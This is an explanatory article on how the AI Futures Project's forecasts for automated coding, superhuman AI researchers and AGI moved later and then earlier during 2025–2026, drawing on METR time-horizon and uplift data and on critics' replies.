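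In a separate comment on the post, a reader objected that METR's tasks and SWE-bench cover only a narrow part of software engineering. On LessWrong, another commenter called METR's measurements the best available data for extrapolation but warned that they were "only one data set" and might not mean what people thought. Kokotajlo agreed that the trend was not conclusive but still considered it the most important single metric to follow.

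This criticism is harder to answer, because both forecasts depend heavily on how horizons relate to real research. But it doesn't justify keeping the earlier dates, because Kokotajlo had used the same trend in the spring to support 2028. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to AI research, he should have been less certain of any date.

### How much of the change GPT-5 explains

Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 before GPT-5 was released, so GPT-5 explains none of that change. It may have contributed to his move to 2035 as one measurement among many, but the stated reason is the new forecasting model. Greenblatt did not say exactly how much of his own change was due to GPT-5, but his reply implies that it was less than half of the ten percentage points he took off his estimate for the start of 2029.

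If the 80% horizon had doubled every four months after o3, as the fast trend implied, GPT-5 would have scored about 38 minutes instead of 25. At Greenblatt's 170 days per doubling, that shortfall delays month-long tasks by about three and a half months, roughly a fifth of the 18 months by which Kokotajlo moved his median. This rough calculation leaves out any effect on how likely Kokotajlo thought an acceleration was, but he described the whole effect of GPT-5 as very small. Most of his 18 months must therefore have come from the revised model, the developer trial and the months that had passed without a breakthrough.

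## Reactions, and the later return to 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review published online in autumn 2025, concluded that everything the scenario had timed for August had essentially happened by the end of September. It put progress about a month behind the scenario and noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. The delay is significant because the scenario had covered only five months by then. If five months of the scenario take six months of real time, events are moving at about 83% of its pace, and its January 2027 arrives in May 2027.

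Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also wrote on X in November 2025 that things were going "somewhat slower" than in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project records his AGI forecast at the time as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In the note they added on 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the mismatch with the scenario's title by citing the difference between their mode and their medians at the time of publication. That explanation leaves open which year they thought most likely by November.

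Inferring a modal year from a story like this one is also a problem, because the authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, and adding up the most likely length of each step usually gives a shorter time than the most likely total. Suppose that each of two steps has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. Each step most likely takes one year, but the chance that both together take two years is only 16%, and the most likely total is four years, at 33%. The authors judged their modal year separately, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to expect events in the scenario to happen too early.

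### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) describes an improved model that divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when that point will arrive, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend, as the old one did, but accounts less crudely for slower growth in computing power and staff.

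The second stage depends on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the third stage, these AIs improve themselves. They pass Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's definition of AGI, on the way to superintelligence.

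The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the delay came from a much lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The group says such improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Kokotajlo was uneasy with the result. Given how much coding agents had improved in the past year, he felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he decided this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

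### What the newspapers made of it

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. A typical story, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

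The AI Futures Project published a correction that named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and some compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with the new model's central estimate, which made the delay look longer than it was. They also mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the site showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and his dates were later. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

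The newspapers were nonetheless right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. These delays, of about two and a half and three and a half years, are small compared with the earlier changes in both men's views. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was still 2050 in the summer of 2022.

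### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the group compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It calculated how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the scenario and found an aggregate pace of about 65%. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, this period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the period back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

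The aggregate depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones first, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The aggregate also combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model that matches the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve Tdko had criticised.

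The weakest result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of its developers. The AI Futures Project had lowered its uplift estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the scenario's first months. Later events in the scenario depend on this speed-up, so good results for revenue or data centres do little to make up for a shortfall in uplift.

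With more data, the group raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%.

### Shorter timelines again

In April 2026, about eight months after Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back, he and his colleagues began moving their dates earlier. His median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which put Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029, before the date he had given after GPT-5.

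Much of the change came from the same time-horizon measure. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend than the old ones, and newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. His date moved by roughly 18 months, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his judgement about what the milestone requires.

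By August 2026 the group had become somewhat less confident in using time horizons to forecast dates. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* describes "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People who disagree about superexponential growth, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had, also get vastly different dates from the same data.

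The group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as models become more capable. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning uplift for software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. If it doubles every $d$ months, the time until the Automated Coder is

$$t = d \cdot \log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

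where $u_0$ is today's uplift and $u_{AC}$ is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

Today's uplift is uncertain. METR's later developer study had measured at most 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With the other two guesses unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4. This 20-month range is narrower than the range that disagreements over time horizons could produce.

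Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if he had not guessed most of the inputs. He made those guesses before seeing the results, but the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
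|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts were still very wide. Lifland's figures in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after October 2070. From August on, the forecasts also assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible.

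That autumn, another forecaster, Todd (2026), scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year that month. Most forecasters had expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would have reached four hours in about June. The curve that Tdko had rightly called implausible showed four hours by the end of 2025, about half a year too early, although METR's revised tasks had also raised recent models' scores.

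### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came in November 2026, from evidence about research at Anthropic. Between August and October, a small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up that research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed internal performance data, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

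The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. As Lorica notes, different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that outsiders can't check most of the evidence the team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

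Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

The AI Futures Project responded five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the findings to mean that AI was now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives a similar figure, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which better AI assistants don't supply.

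The group estimated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, its own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The group's dates had moved later mainly because the group assumed in its December 2025 model that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate directly contradicted that assumption.

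All the authors now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
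| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, since nearly all of them rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work. The last method also has the weakness of discarding more than 96% of even Kokotajlo's August runs and relying on the few that remain. That is reasonable if the model was wrong because its settings were slightly off, but if its structure was wrong, the surviving runs may be no better than the others. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. Adding their estimate that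 the speed-up had been 1.2 in May made the forecast slower, because it implied slower growth than most of the surviving runs had.

They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

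### Replies to the November forecast

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not with all of it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them were correcting an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. That criticism applies to the group's August update, which gave limited weight to Anthropic's staff surveys.

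Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

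Tadepalli also questions how much AI speeds up each researcher. Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. His explainer had used a more cautious factor of seven, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. But he calculates that if researchers worked seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was 40% of headcount. By his calculation, this implies people work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12.

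OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding assistant, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. His two explanations together give a speedup of about 1.4 (1.24 times 1.12), well short of METR's central estimate of 2. But METR also gets 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If that analysis is the better one, Tadepalli's account could explain the whole acceleration with only a small contribution from AI. If progress has in fact doubled, something else must account for the rest, and AI is the obvious candidate.

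Tadepalli sees further evidence that better internal AI is not yet decisive in Google DeepMind's new Gemini models, which had caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This argument is weaker because it relies on released models, and he accepts that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased ones.

His objection to the TED-AI forecast doesn't depend on any of these numbers. METR studied AI research, where many tasks have clear answers and results come back quickly. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate such work but still doubt that it will soon match experts in every other field, where data are harder to collect. METR's report provides no evidence about that step, and the group had little of its own. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described its model's translation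 from AI research ability to general ability as "very rough", and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model's estimate of the speed of this later stage less than its date for the Automated Coder.
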